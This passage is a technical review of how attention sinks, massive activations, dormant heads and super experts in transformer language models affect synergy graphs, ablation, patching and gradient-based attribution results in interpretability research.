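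Models without sinks can still have such a switch. GPT-OSS adds a learned number to the softmax denominator. This number absorbs attention but has no value vector. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), MiMo-V2-Flash uses the same kind of fix, while Qwen3-Next has explicit gates. In all three models, something other than the first token can scale a head's output up and down. Fu and colleagues add that DeepSeek-V4 has the learned number but still gives the first token substantial attention.

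### Dormant heads

A head with a nearly closed gate contributes little, and researchers call it dormant. Some heads are dormant only on certain kinds of text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B that is active on code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia text. The model's predictions on the code relied strongly on this head.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing a head that gave most of its attention to the start token barely changed accuracy on MMLU. When they pruned the heads with the strongest sinks at a pruning ratio of 12.5%, Gemma-3-4B's average accuracy on eight tests fell from 64.8% to 64.1%, whereas the better of two standard pruning methods lowered it to 59.4%. Heavier pruning did more harm, and at 25% Llama-3.1-8B's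 perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55.

Attention to the first token, however, misses some dormant heads. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 measures of inactivity on 14 models, selecting the heads to set to zero separately for each input. With the best measure for each model, about 12% of heads on average could be zeroed while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original. Attention to the first token identified fewer than 5% of heads. The most reliable measure was the average length of a head's output relative to other heads in its layer.

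This result supports the part of the hypothesis that says output length indicates whether a head is active, but weakens the part that links short outputs to the first token. Heads can have short outputs for other reasons, such as attending to several tokens with short value vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, the heads with the shortest outputs were mostly not the ones with the strongest attention to the first token. However, this comparison used averages for each head, while the graphs discussed next depend on how each head's output changes from one token to the next.

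### The synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues built their graphs from the lengths of the output vectors of heads in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and of experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite, using prompts from six categories that ranged from grammar correction to creative thinking. The sink at the start of the prompt isn't one of the 100 generated tokens they recorded, so a single extreme token cannot create the correlations the way one can in channel graphs. The sink can affect the recorded lengths only through the attention generated tokens give it.

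For every pair of heads, they measured only the redundancy and synergy that persist from one token to the next. They ranked the heads by average synergy and by average redundancy, then subtracted one rank from the other. In every model family, the middle layers, which they call a synergistic core, were the most synergistic, and the early and late layers were the most redundant.

They also treated the synergy and redundancy values as edge weights in two separate graphs. The synergy graph had higher global efficiency, while the redundancy graph had higher modularity, so it divided more clearly into communities. Earlier work had found the same contrast in the human brain.

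The core is absent from untrained networks and forms gradually over the training of Pythia-1B. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that learning, not the architecture, produces it. Sinks could still be a cause, because they also appear only with training. Fu and colleagues found that, in models with 0.6 to 2 billion parameters, the differences between heads' average gates grew during training and then levelled off.

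Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, applied the same measure to only ten mathematical questions and found a similar pattern in five models. They also standardised each series, which removes differences in scale between heads but not any shared rise and fall, so the replication does not test the hypothesis.

### Why unrelated heads can score as synergistic

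A calculation suggests that sharing a switch would move heads away from the synergistic core, contrary to what one might expect. It assumes two heads whose output lengths are normally distributed, each with a correlation of $\phi$ from one token to the next. The two lengths have a correlation of $c$ with each other because of a common switch, and neither head influences the other.

Zhang and colleagues set the information shared by several sources equal to the smallest amount that any one of them carries. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* attributes the same rule to the study by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues. Under this rule, the persistent redundancy and synergy of the two heads, in bits, are

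$$R=-\tfrac12\log_2(1-\phi^2c^2),\qquad S=-\log_2(1-\phi^2)-R$$

for any $c$ below 1. The table uses $\phi=0.8$. These are illustrative calculations, not published results.

| Correlation between the heads | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 1.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Two unrelated heads get the highest synergy score, although nothing combines their information. A shared switch raises their redundancy and lowers their synergy. The likely reason is that the minimum rule in general gives only an upper bound on redundancy, as the 2026 paper on emergence notes. A decomposition that overstates redundancy must also overstate synergy, because the total information is fixed.

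The synergistic core could therefore consist partly of heads whose outputs vary separately, surrounded by heads that switch on and off together. This would also explain the shapes of the two graphs. Unrelated heads would all have strong edges to one another in the synergy graph, making its paths short, and each group of heads that switch together would form a module in the redundancy graph.

The location of sinks only partly fits this explanation. Sok and colleagues found them concentrated in the deeper layers of Gemma-3-4B, where Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found mostly redundancy. But the early layers of the same model were also redundant even though sinks were weak there, so something else must account for the redundancy in those layers.

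In DeepSeek V2 Lite, routing could also make experts active together, with or without a sink, because each token activates only a few experts and the model may tend to select certain experts for the same tokens. This is also a suspicion rather than a published finding.

### What the interventions establish

The models clearly depend on the core. When Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues disabled heads or experts in order of synergy, the models' predictions changed more than when they disabled them in random order. They also added noise to a quarter of the components and tested the models on mathematical problems. Performance fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic quarter and least when it was in the most redundant quarter.

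Dormant heads could explain part of this result. If many redundant heads are dormant, disabling them should do little harm, and a random selection will contain some of them. Disabling the most synergistic heads would then do more harm simply because those heads are active. A fairer comparison would match the two groups by the average norm of their outputs.

The fine-tuning experiments are harder to explain by dormant heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while updating only half of its heads, and repeated each version five times. With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half outperformed training a random half by about 1.4 standard deviations and training the redundant half by about 5. With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference. If the redundant heads were dormant, training only those heads should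 have given worse results with both methods.

Other evidence for the importance of middle layers doesn't depend on output lengths. Zhang and colleagues gave models short sequences that followed the same pattern in two vocabularies, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained a classifier on one vocabulary to recognise the pattern from what each layer added to the residual stream, then tested it on the other. The classifier worked best in middle layers, where the identity of the visible word was harder to recover. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) also found that TinyLlama's most important heads were in layers 8 to 16 of 22.

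These results make it plausible that middle layers turn words into more abstract relations, but they don't show that the heads with the highest synergy scores do this by combining information from other heads. Researchers can test for a combined effect by disabling heads together as well as separately.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) applied mean ablation to all 1,024 subsets of ten heads in GPT-2, on a task where the model must work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. It measured synergy, which here means that one head's effect on the answer depends on another head. The strongest synergy, 0.383, was between heads that continue repeated patterns and heads that suppress the wrong name, and their redundancy was only 0.003. Three heads had almost no effect alone but contributed in pairs. The lengths of the heads' outputs cannot show this kind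 of dependence.

### A small world in which important heads are not bridges

Huang and colleagues compare heads by their average queries on 400 reasoning questions instead of by output lengths. For each pair of heads, they look for directions in which the queries vary together, then add up the correlations after a transformation that gives the strongest ones extra weight. The 25% of pairs with the highest totals become edges.

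Models with a higher small-world index predicted the correct answers better. On the easier of two sets of questions, the index ranged from 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B to 1.82 in Qwen3-14B, and the six models ranked in the same order by index as by performance. The index also rose with performance during the training of Pythia-6.9B, from 0.68 to 1.01. But a random graph has an index of about 1, so most of the Pythia checkpoints had no small-world structure by this measure. The reported variation between runs was also large, at 0.85 for the first Pythia checkpoint.

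Huang and colleagues then estimated each head's importance in Llama-3.2-3B from how much the prediction error would change if the head's output were scaled slightly. Among the most important quarter of heads, 89.3% had a bridge score at or below the median, compared with 36.9% of the rest. The bridge score is the weighted participation coefficient, so the important heads had most of their edges in one or a few communities.

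This is evidence against treating importance as a sign of integration. If a high participation coefficient identified the heads that integrate information, and the model depended on those heads, important heads should have had high bridge scores. Either most important heads are not integrators or the bridge score doesn't measure integration. The second is quite possible because an edge in this graph means two heads' queries vary together, and a head that combines information from two communities need not resemble the heads in either.

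The contrast may also be partly between active and dormant heads. Scaling an output that is almost zero changes almost nothing, so this method rates dormant heads as unimportant. The printed formula also gives a head with no edges a bridge score of 1, the maximum. If the code does the same, some unimportant heads count as perfect bridges only because they have no connections. Huang and colleagues also report that important heads more often have a "core score" above the median, at 49.4% against 23.8%. By these percentages, only 30% of all heads are above the median, which is possible only if many have exactly the same score.

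Pruning results independently support the scores' practical value. Huang and colleagues removed fewer weights from heads with low bridge scores and high core scores, and from layers with many such heads. In Llama-3.2-3B with 70% of weights removed, this lowered perplexity from 70.7 to about 50. Most of the benefit appears to come from choosing the right layers. In Qwen3-8B at the same pruning level, perplexity was 20.1 with both kinds of score, 30.3 with layer scores alone and 40.1 with head scores alone. The scores may therefore partly reflect depth, and sinks also vary with depth.

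### Where the sink could enter through queries

Huang and colleagues subtract each head's average query over the 400 questions before comparing heads. This removes any constant tendency of the queries to point towards the sink's key and leaves only the differences between questions.

Such differences could still create edges. If many heads attend less to the sink on harder questions, for example, their queries would share one direction of variation, which the comparison method would detect. The transformation turns a correlation of 0.99 into 2.65 and 0.5 into 0.55, so one strongly shared direction would count nearly as much as five moderately shared ones.

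The sink could also remove edges. The similarity of two heads is a sum over directions, and Huang and colleagues keep enough directions to cover 99% of the variation in each head's queries. For two unrelated heads compared over 400 questions, the squared correlations would add up by chance to about 1 if each head has 20 directions, and to about 25 if each has 100. A head whose queries vary mainly in how strongly they point to the sink would have few directions, and so few edges. Heads with more varied queries could become hubs through chance correlations alone. These are calculations and suspicions rather than published findings. Shuffling the questions separately for each head would show how many edges chance produces.

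### Super experts

In mixture-of-experts models, a handful of experts produce the massive activations. Su, Li and colleagues (2025) call these experts "super experts" in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*. They record each expert's largest output value and classify the expert as super if that value is in the top 0.5% for the model, the value exceeds a tenth of the model's highest value, and the expert is in a layer where massive activations form.

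Only three of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 6,144 experts meet these conditions. They are in layers 1, 2 and 3, with largest outputs of 744, 540 and 430. The next highest value in the model is 63.5. The same experts stood out on encyclopedia text, mathematics and code, and still did after post-training.

To measure how important these experts are, Su and colleagues skipped them whenever a model selected them, then tested the models on text prediction and GSM8K math problems.

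| Model | Super experts | Perplexity, before and after | GSM8K accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 8.70, 59.86 | 89.6%, 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 6.31, 10.75 | 37.8%, 9.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 3.84, 6.23 | 57.3%, 24.3% |

Skipping the same number of random experts changed almost nothing. The damage was worse when Qwen3-30B-A3B worked through problems at length. Its score on MATH-500, a harder set of math problems, fell from 88% to 1.4%, and it repeated itself until it reached the maximum length.

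Without the three experts, the model's massive activations disappeared and attention to the first token fell by around 90% in most layers. Three experts in the last layer also produced extreme values, but skipping them left perplexity at 8.71, so large outputs alone don't explain the damage. The super experts differ because they act on the sink token early enough to create the massive activations that later layers depend on.

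If components were ranked by how much removing them affects the model, super experts would be among the most important. But the router sends the first token of any text to them with exceptionally high scores, and the causal mask prevents that token from receiving information from later tokens, so at that token super experts cannot be combining information from different parts of the input.

One of the models with a synergistic core, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, also has two super experts, in layers 3 and 4. Their extreme outputs occur at the first token, which is not in the series of 100 generated tokens, so they need not be hubs in the synergy graph. They could still affect the ablation test. A random quarter of the experts has about a 44% chance of including at least one of the two. Disabling them would make random ablation look more harmful, so the test would understate the advantage of the synergistic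 order. If the synergistic order included them early, the test would overstate that advantage. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do not report where these two experts rank.

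## Do graphs built from causal effects avoid the problem?

Only some do. An effective-connectivity graph has an edge wherever changing one component would change another, so its edges depend on what the researcher changes the component to. Setting the first token's massive activations to zero can ruin a model's predictions, while setting them to their average barely changes the predictions. Copying them from another prompt with the same first token has no effect. Many large graphs use gradients instead of interventions. In those graphs, the first token's score depends on how the method treats normalisation.

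### What each intervention removes

Suppose a component has the activity $x=\mu+\delta$, where $\mu$ is its average over many texts and $\delta$ is its deviation on the current text. If a later quantity depends on $x$ linearly with weight $w$, the three usual interventions have these effects:

| Intervention | Replacement for $x$ | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | $w(\mu+\delta)$ |
| Mean ablation | $\mu$ | $w\delta$ |
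| Patching from a second prompt | $\mu+\delta'$ | $w(\delta-\delta')$ |

The choice matters little for most components, because their average is no larger than their usual deviation, but it matters for massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues measured these over 100 texts and found that the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0. In LLaMA2-13B, the figures were −1,277.5 and 14.6. Setting these values to zero therefore moves them about 18 and 88 standard deviations from their average, far outside their range in normal use.

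### Zeroing four values collapses a model

Sun, Chen and colleagues compared zero and mean ablation. They changed the massive activations only in the layer where these first appear, and let the rest of the model run as usual. In LLaMA2-7B, they changed at most four values per text. They measured accuracy as the average over five multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Measure | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
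|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on WikiText | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Accuracy | 68.95% | 36.75% | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Perplexity on WikiText | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| LLaMA2-13B | Accuracy | 71.94% | 37.50% | 71.92% |

Guessing would score about 40% on these tests, so zeroing the massive activations left both models no better than chance. Zeroing the same number of values of typical size did no harm.

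Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as biases, which are constants that a model adds regardless of the input. They found that every later token in LLaMA2-7B receives nearly the same contribution from the tokens with massive activations. They also trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each head, so that the head could attend to an explicit constant. This model performed as well as the standard one and had no massive activations.

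The same contrast appears in vision transformers. In CLIP, zeroing the two largest massive activations clearly lowered accuracy, while setting them to their means made almost no difference. Sun, Chen and colleagues also tested DINOv2 models trained with four registers. Replacing every register in every layer with its average over 10,000 images changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points in four model sizes. In the largest model, the token that summarises the image gives most of its last-layer attention to one of these registers. That register would be a hub in an attention graph but have almost no edges in a graph built from mean ablation.

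### Mean ablation gives the same answer across models and zero ablation does not

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on many more models, with the start token included. The table gives perplexity on WikiText.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to mean | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 6.40 | $2.76\times10^{24}$ |
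| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 4.99 | $2.62\times10^{7}$ |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.08 | 6.23 |

A graph built from zero ablation would therefore make massive activations the most important components of Mistral-7B but fairly minor ones in Phi-4. Owen and colleagues found no clear sign that distinguishes the two kinds of model, though they noticed a weak tendency for zeroing to do more damage where massive activations rise steeply in the first layers and then stay constant. In Falcon-2-11B, they rise in several steps. Since the experiment zeroes them only where they first appear, later layers of such a model may build them up again, though this is speculation rather than a published finding.

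In the replication, the explicit constant again shrank the massive activations of GPT-2, but not those of a Llama-style model with 1 billion parameters, where the largest activation was 1,416 without the constant and 1,512 with it. The existing constant is also not necessarily the best one for the model. Shi and colleagues improved performance on several tasks by making the hidden state of the token with massive activations less uniform across texts.

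Researchers still often ablate activations only by setting them to zero. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* zeroes the four largest activations of a small GPT trained on Shakespeare, which lowers the model's accuracy from 63.48% to 25.98%. Zeroing the six largest in Pythia-160M lowers accuracy from 41.21% to 21.09%. Zeroing random activations makes almost no difference in either model. Small adversarial changes to the input also alter the models' predictions more often after zeroing, and the paper concludes that massive activations make models robust. But zeroing removes the constant together with any variation, as it did when Zheng and colleagues zeroed their hub channels, so the test cannot show which of the two provides the robustness.

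### The average must come from the same position

Mean ablation leaves the constant in place only if the first token's value is replaced with a mean taken over the first tokens of many texts. Suppose a channel has the value 2,000 at the first of 512 tokens and 0.2 at the others. Its mean over the whole text is about 4, so replacing the first token's value with this mean is almost the same as setting it to zero. Owen and colleagues calculated one mean for first tokens and another for all later ones.

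An experiment on hybrid models shows the difference in practice. These models use standard attention in some layers and linear attention, which compresses earlier tokens into a fixed-size summary, in the rest. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that massive activations in these models rise just before each standard attention layer. When they zeroed the first token's four largest values at the input to each of these layers, average accuracy on ten tasks across six models fell from 51.63% to 29.43%.

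In two of the models, they also replaced the values with channel means. This removed the spikes too, and accuracy on retrieval tasks fell. Because these means removed the spikes, they cannot be averages of the spike values over many texts. Despite its name, this intervention therefore resembles zero ablation more than the mean ablation of Sun, Chen and colleagues.

Zeroing a massive activation also enlarges the token's other channels after normalisation, because they are divided by a smaller number. In the earlier example from LLaMA2-7B, they would grow by a factor of more than 150. Su, Sun and colleagues kept the divisor at its original value, and zeroing still did substantial damage. The missing values therefore matter in themselves, but zero ablation without this control measures both effects together.

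### Patching gives the first token a score of exactly zero

Patching uses two prompts that differ in some detail, usually one that changes the right answer. The researcher copies a component's activity from the model's run on one prompt into its run on the other and records how the prediction changes. In a common test, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The other prompt might replace the second "John" with a third name.

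If both prompts begin with the same token, the causal mask makes its state identical in every layer of the two runs ($\delta=\delta'$ in the notation above), so copying it has zero effect, apart from rounding errors. The same is true of every other token before the first difference between the prompts. If the prompts have no start token and begin with different words, the first token's state after the amplifying block is still nearly the same in both, so the effect should be small. In vision transformers without a causal mask, there is no such guarantee.

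A score of zero here means the component is the same in both prompts, not that the model can work without it. Patching would give the first token of LLaMA2-7B a score of zero, even though zeroing two of its values can make the model's performance collapse.

Sinks can still affect a patching graph through the attention heads. If a head attends more to the sink in one prompt than in the other, its output changes, and patching that output may change the prediction. The graph then shows an effect of the head, not of the first token. This is appropriate because the head's behaviour differs between the prompts.

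The result also depends on the second prompt, because a patching graph shows what distinguishes two particular prompts. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) examined a task in which GPT-2 completes a range of years, such as "from 1732 to 17", with a later year. Earlier work had used a second prompt in which the first year ends in 01. Ferrando and Voita found that GPT-2 relied on the same heads for that prompt as for the original, which makes sense because a year after 01 must still be larger. When they used a year ending in 00, the heads that earlier work had linked to the comparison became less important.

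### Gradients and normalisation

An intervention needs a separate run of the model for each component, which is slow for large graphs. Gradients give an estimate for all components at once. The usual score multiplies each channel's value by the gradient of the output $f$ with respect to that channel:

$$R(x_i)=x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

If $f$ were linear, this would be exactly the effect of zero ablation. But blocks read the hidden state through normalisation, which ignores the vector's length. For any positive $c$, the output of such a branch satisfies $f(cx)=f(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$ at $c=1$ gives

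$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=0$$

The scores of all channels add up to zero, whatever the branch computes after normalisation.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived a more exact version. In practice, normalisation adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the variance to avoid division by zero, so a small part of the total survives. If $y$ is the normalised vector, then

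$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\sum_j R(y_j)$$

Llama models use the mean square in place of the variance. In an illustrative calculation with $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, a token whose values all have size 0.2 would keep about 1/4,000 of the total, while a token with a single value of 2,000 among 4,096 channels would keep about one part in 100 million.

The residual stream also carries the hidden state past each block without normalising it, so the total for a token in a full transformer need not be zero. But at the first token, the middle blocks add very little to the massive activations. Scaling the whole vector would hardly change the normalised input to these blocks, so their part of the total should stay close to zero. This argument fails once a late block has cancelled the massive activations.

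*LibraGrad* (2024) shows that a popular refinement, integrated gradients, has the same weakness. That method averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the actual vector. If the baseline is zero, all vectors along the line have the same direction and are nearly identical after normalisation. The change happens very near the zero vector, between the steps, so with a fixed number of steps the scores for a normalisation layer approach zero as $\epsilon$ does.

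### Freezing the normalisation brings the constant back

Ali and colleagues wanted the scores of all inputs to add up to the model's output, so they treated the divisor in the normalisation as a constant when calculating gradients. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that this makes the layer linear, and that a similar rule works for the normalisation variant in Llama models. Ali and colleagues also treated the attention weights as constants, so queries and keys receive no credit. *Playing the network backward* (2026) makes both choices.

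Freezing the divisor removes the cancellation, so a massive activation gets full credit for its share of the normalised vector. Suppose a token has two channels with the values 100 and 1, and the first is 100 on every text. The model normalises the vector and subtracts the second channel from the first, which gives 1.40. The table shows how much the methods' scores for the large channel can differ. These are illustrative calculations, not published results.

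| Method | Score of the large channel |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 2.81 |
| Zero ablation with a frozen divisor | 1.41 |
| Mean ablation or patching | 0 |
| Value times gradient | 0.014 |
| Value times gradient with a frozen divisor | 1.41 |

The frozen score is 100 times the ordinary one, and both differ from the effect of removing the channel. All three numbers are correct. Zero ablation and frozen gradients measure how much the output depends on the channel being present, while mean ablation and patching measure how much it depends on the channel's variation, which alone can carry information about the text.

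### Attribution graphs and the start token

Attribution graphs use such scores to trace an output back through a model. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds them from input tokens, output scores and units inside the feed-forward blocks. It treats attention weights and other nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers. The scores of all hidden-state values in a layer add up to the output, which implies that it treats the normalisation as fixed too.

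Arora and colleagues traced how much each input token contributed to the activity of 128 random units per layer in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using text from the web. In later layers, most of the contribution came from the start token. They suspect that this reflects the attention sink, and they leave the start token out of the units' input profiles in all their experiments. The start token's share is likely large because the causal mask prevents the first position from receiving information from any other token, so any constant that later tokens pick up from that position must trace back to the start token's embedding.

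Excluding the start token matters because ADAG groups units partly by the cosine similarity of their input profiles. Suppose two units each receive 80% of their input from the start token and the rest in equal parts from ten other tokens, none of which they share. Their similarity is 0.99 if the start token is included and 0 if it is excluded. If ADAG kept the start token, many unrelated units in later layers could look alike.

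Excluding only the start token is a crude correction because it misses sinks at later tokens, such as the first full stop in LLaMA2-7B. In layers where the start token supplies most of a unit's activity, the remaining scores also account for less than half of that activity.

The graphs still led Arora and colleagues to units with specific effects. When Llama had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it gave Austin a probability of 96.5%. Setting a group of units related to capitals to zero made Texas the most likely answer, at 93.4%. Switching off a group related to Dallas and Texas lowered Austin to 52.7% and raised Oklahoma to 22.1%. These errors are too orderly to come from a general collapse like the one that follows the loss of a massive activation.

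In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) use attribution graphs to study models that answer questions from retrieved documents. They too fix attention weights and normalisation, then combine the scores into a graph with tokens as nodes. For each of three datasets, they compared 500 correct and 500 wrong answers by Llama-3 8B Instruct. The graphs of correct answers had longer paths, a higher average degree and a lower maximum PageRank. Guo and colleagues conclude that wrong answers rely too heavily on a few dominant nodes.

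The main text does not mention excluding the first token, but the effect of excluding it would depend on the measure. A start token with an edge to every other token adds just under 2 to the average degree, as Guo and colleagues define it, and at most one step to the longest path. Maximum PageRank has a more basic problem, because edges run from earlier tokens to later ones, which favours the end of the text. The node with the highest PageRank may therefore rank highest because of its position, though this is a suspicion rather than a published finding.

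Guo and colleagues also rescaled attention in some layers, strengthening it among the question's tokens and weakening it to the retrieved text. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6% on 667 questions with misleading passages mixed in. This result supports their account of how the model uses the question, but the rescaling did not target the dominant nodes.

Their graphs rely on transcoders, which replace each feed-forward block with a larger set of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Sparse autoencoders do the same for a hidden state. Training usually minimises the squared error of the reconstruction. In another illustrative calculation, a single value of 2,000 at the first token has a square of 4 million. If the text has 512 tokens with 4,096 values of size 0.2 each, the squares of all values at the other 511 tokens add up to only about 84,000. Unless the developers drop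 the first token or rescale it, reproducing its constant could take priority over everything else in the text.

### A large contribution is not always a causal effect

Ferrando and Voita avoid gradients altogether. In their graphs, each node is the sum of the vectors that flow into it, and a vector $z$ counts as important if it lies close to the sum $y$:

$$\mathrm{proximity}(z,y)=\max\left(\lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert z-y\rVert_1,\;0\right)$$

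The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up absolute values. The edge weight is each proximity divided by the total over all incoming vectors. Proximity cannot exceed the length of $z$, so a sink token with a very short value vector gets a small weight even when a head gives that token 80% of its attention. This is a clear improvement on using the attention weights.

Constants can still get large weights if the vectors that carry them are long. In the task with Mary and John, Ferrando and Voita found several heads that appeared in the graph for nearly every prompt but were not in the circuit that earlier work had found by patching. When they subtracted the results for prompts with three different names, these heads disappeared. The heads were useful on both kinds of prompt, and only the comparison showed that their function was not specific to the task.

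In *Harmonic Circuit*, Yu and Xia (2026) tested how well such weights predict causal effects. They built the graphs for two music models, which had to predict the final chord in 963 folk tunes written as text. Starting from the prediction, they followed the strongest edges backwards until every token was included. In ChatMusician-7B, this selected 1.7% of all edges between tokens. Setting the attention weights of those edges to zero made 83.2% of the previously correct predictions wrong.

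Most of the selected edges contributed little to this effect. Yu and Xia removed equal numbers of edges of each type. Removing edges within a single chord symbol did the most harm, although these made up only 10.7% of the selection. Removing edges outside chord symbols, which made up 58.0%, did no more harm than removing random edges. The pattern was similar in the smaller model, MuPT-190M, where edges outside chord symbols made up 67.8%.

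The first token may also affect the comparison with random edges. The procedure continues until it has reached every token, so it always selects at least one edge from the first token. In a text of 200 tokens, only 1% of edges between tokens start at the first token, so a random sample of the same size would usually contain few of them. If the model relies on a constant from the first token, removing the selected edges could do extra damage unrelated to harmony. This is a suspicion, and the effect would be small if the first token's value vectors are as short in these models as in others.

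## Do these components integrate information?

The first token of a causal language model cannot integrate information, because it receives none from the rest of the text. Most explanations of why sinks and massive activations are useful involve other functions, such as supplying a constant or limiting how much tokens mix. However, sinks later in a text can receive information from other tokens, and so can any token in a bidirectional model. In several vision transformers, the outlier tokens contain a lot of information about the whole image.

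### Three roles

A head's output can be split between the sink $s$ and all other tokens as $o_i=A_{is}v_s+(1-A_{is})\,u_i$. The sink supplies a constant if its value vector $v_s$ is the same on every text. Its share of attention $A_{is}$ regulates mixing, because a larger share leaves less for the other tokens. The sink passes on combined task information only if $v_s$ changes with the contents of several other tokens and the answer depends on that change.

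Only the third role makes a token an integrative hub. A model may also depend heavily on the other two, so a large accuracy drop after ablating a token does not show which role it has.

### Why the first token cannot combine anything

Since only attention moves information between tokens and the first token attends only to itself, its hidden state after layer $\ell$ is a function of the first token $x_1$ alone:

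$$h_1^{(\ell)}=F_\ell(x_1)$$

With causal attention, the first token's state $h_1^{(\ell)}$ depends only on that token, for any trained weights and any number of layers. If every text begins with the same start token, $h_1^{(\ell)}$ is the same on every text and contains no information about what follows. Without a fixed start token, the state can vary with the first word, but a single word leaves nothing to combine. Similarly, the tokens of a fixed system prompt can combine information from one another but not from the user's text.

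Later tokens' attention to the first token varies with the text, which is why sink scores can help predict hallucinations, but this variation comes from the attending tokens and the heads.

A full stop in the middle of a text is different because it can attend to everything before it. Once it has massive activations, normalisation shrinks its other channels, so the blocks that follow read a nearly constant vector there. But the residual stream still holds the other channels at full size, and a late block cancels the massive values. A full stop could therefore carry information about its sentence through the middle layers, and that information could become readable again near the end. This follows from the architecture and is not a published finding.

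Later sinks also come in more than one kind. Those in earlier studies resembled the start token because they appeared at the same layer, persisted through the network and drew a lot of attention. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, by Wong, Zhang and colleagues, identifies a class of sinks that differs fundamentally from these, so results for one kind may not hold for the other.

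### Sinks as a brake on mixing

After many layers of attention, all tokens' representations can become alike, which Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, call over-mixing. They measure mixing by how strongly a small change to token $i$ in the input affects token $j$ after $L$ layers, and prove an upper bound:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}}\right\|\le C^L\sum_{\text{paths }i\to j}\bar\alpha_{j,k_{L-1}}\cdots\bar\alpha_{k_1,i}$$

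The sum covers every path of $L$ steps from $i$ to $j$. Each $\bar\alpha$ adds up the heads' attention weights for one step, plus a term for the residual connection, and $C$ limits how much a layer can amplify a change. Attention to the first token lowers the bound, because no path from another token runs through it. For example, if a head puts 0.8 of each token's attention on the first token, each step between ordinary tokens has a weight of at most 0.2, and the product of three such steps is at most 0.008.

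To test this in Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread. It affected the other tokens much more when they removed the start token. But removing the start token can also damage a model in other ways, so changes might spread further for reasons unrelated to the sink. In a model of 120 million parameters that they had trained with a fixed start token, removing it cut the share of heads with a sink from 90.84% to 0.05%, but also raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

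Their training experiments avoid this problem. Models trained on 128-token texts developed almost no sinks, while models trained on longer texts developed many and reached a similar loss. Sinks were also more common in larger models. The share of heads that gave the start token at least 0.8 of their attention was 46.0% in Llama 3.1 8B, 73.5% in the 70B model and 78.3% in the 405B model. Both trends fit the account, since mixing increases with context length and model depth, but the Llama comparison is only a correlation.

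Sun, Canziani and colleagues concluded that sinks mainly help models predict from short contexts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they limit mixing in long ones. Gated models also perform well with almost no sinks, so sinks are only one way to control mixing.

The regulating role is easiest to see in a single head, such as one that Barbero and colleagues describe in the first layer of Gemma 7B. This head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. The apostrophe's value vector is the longest in the text and the start token's is the shortest, so the head writes a large update after an apostrophe and almost nothing elsewhere.

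Massive activations may also have a regulatory role. According to *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, sinks reduce mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations reduce mixing between ordinary tokens and the sink. In *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, Qiu proposes a more general function, in which a few outliers act with softmax or normalisation to rescale everything else. Neither account requires the outliers to combine information.

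### Compression of the middle layers

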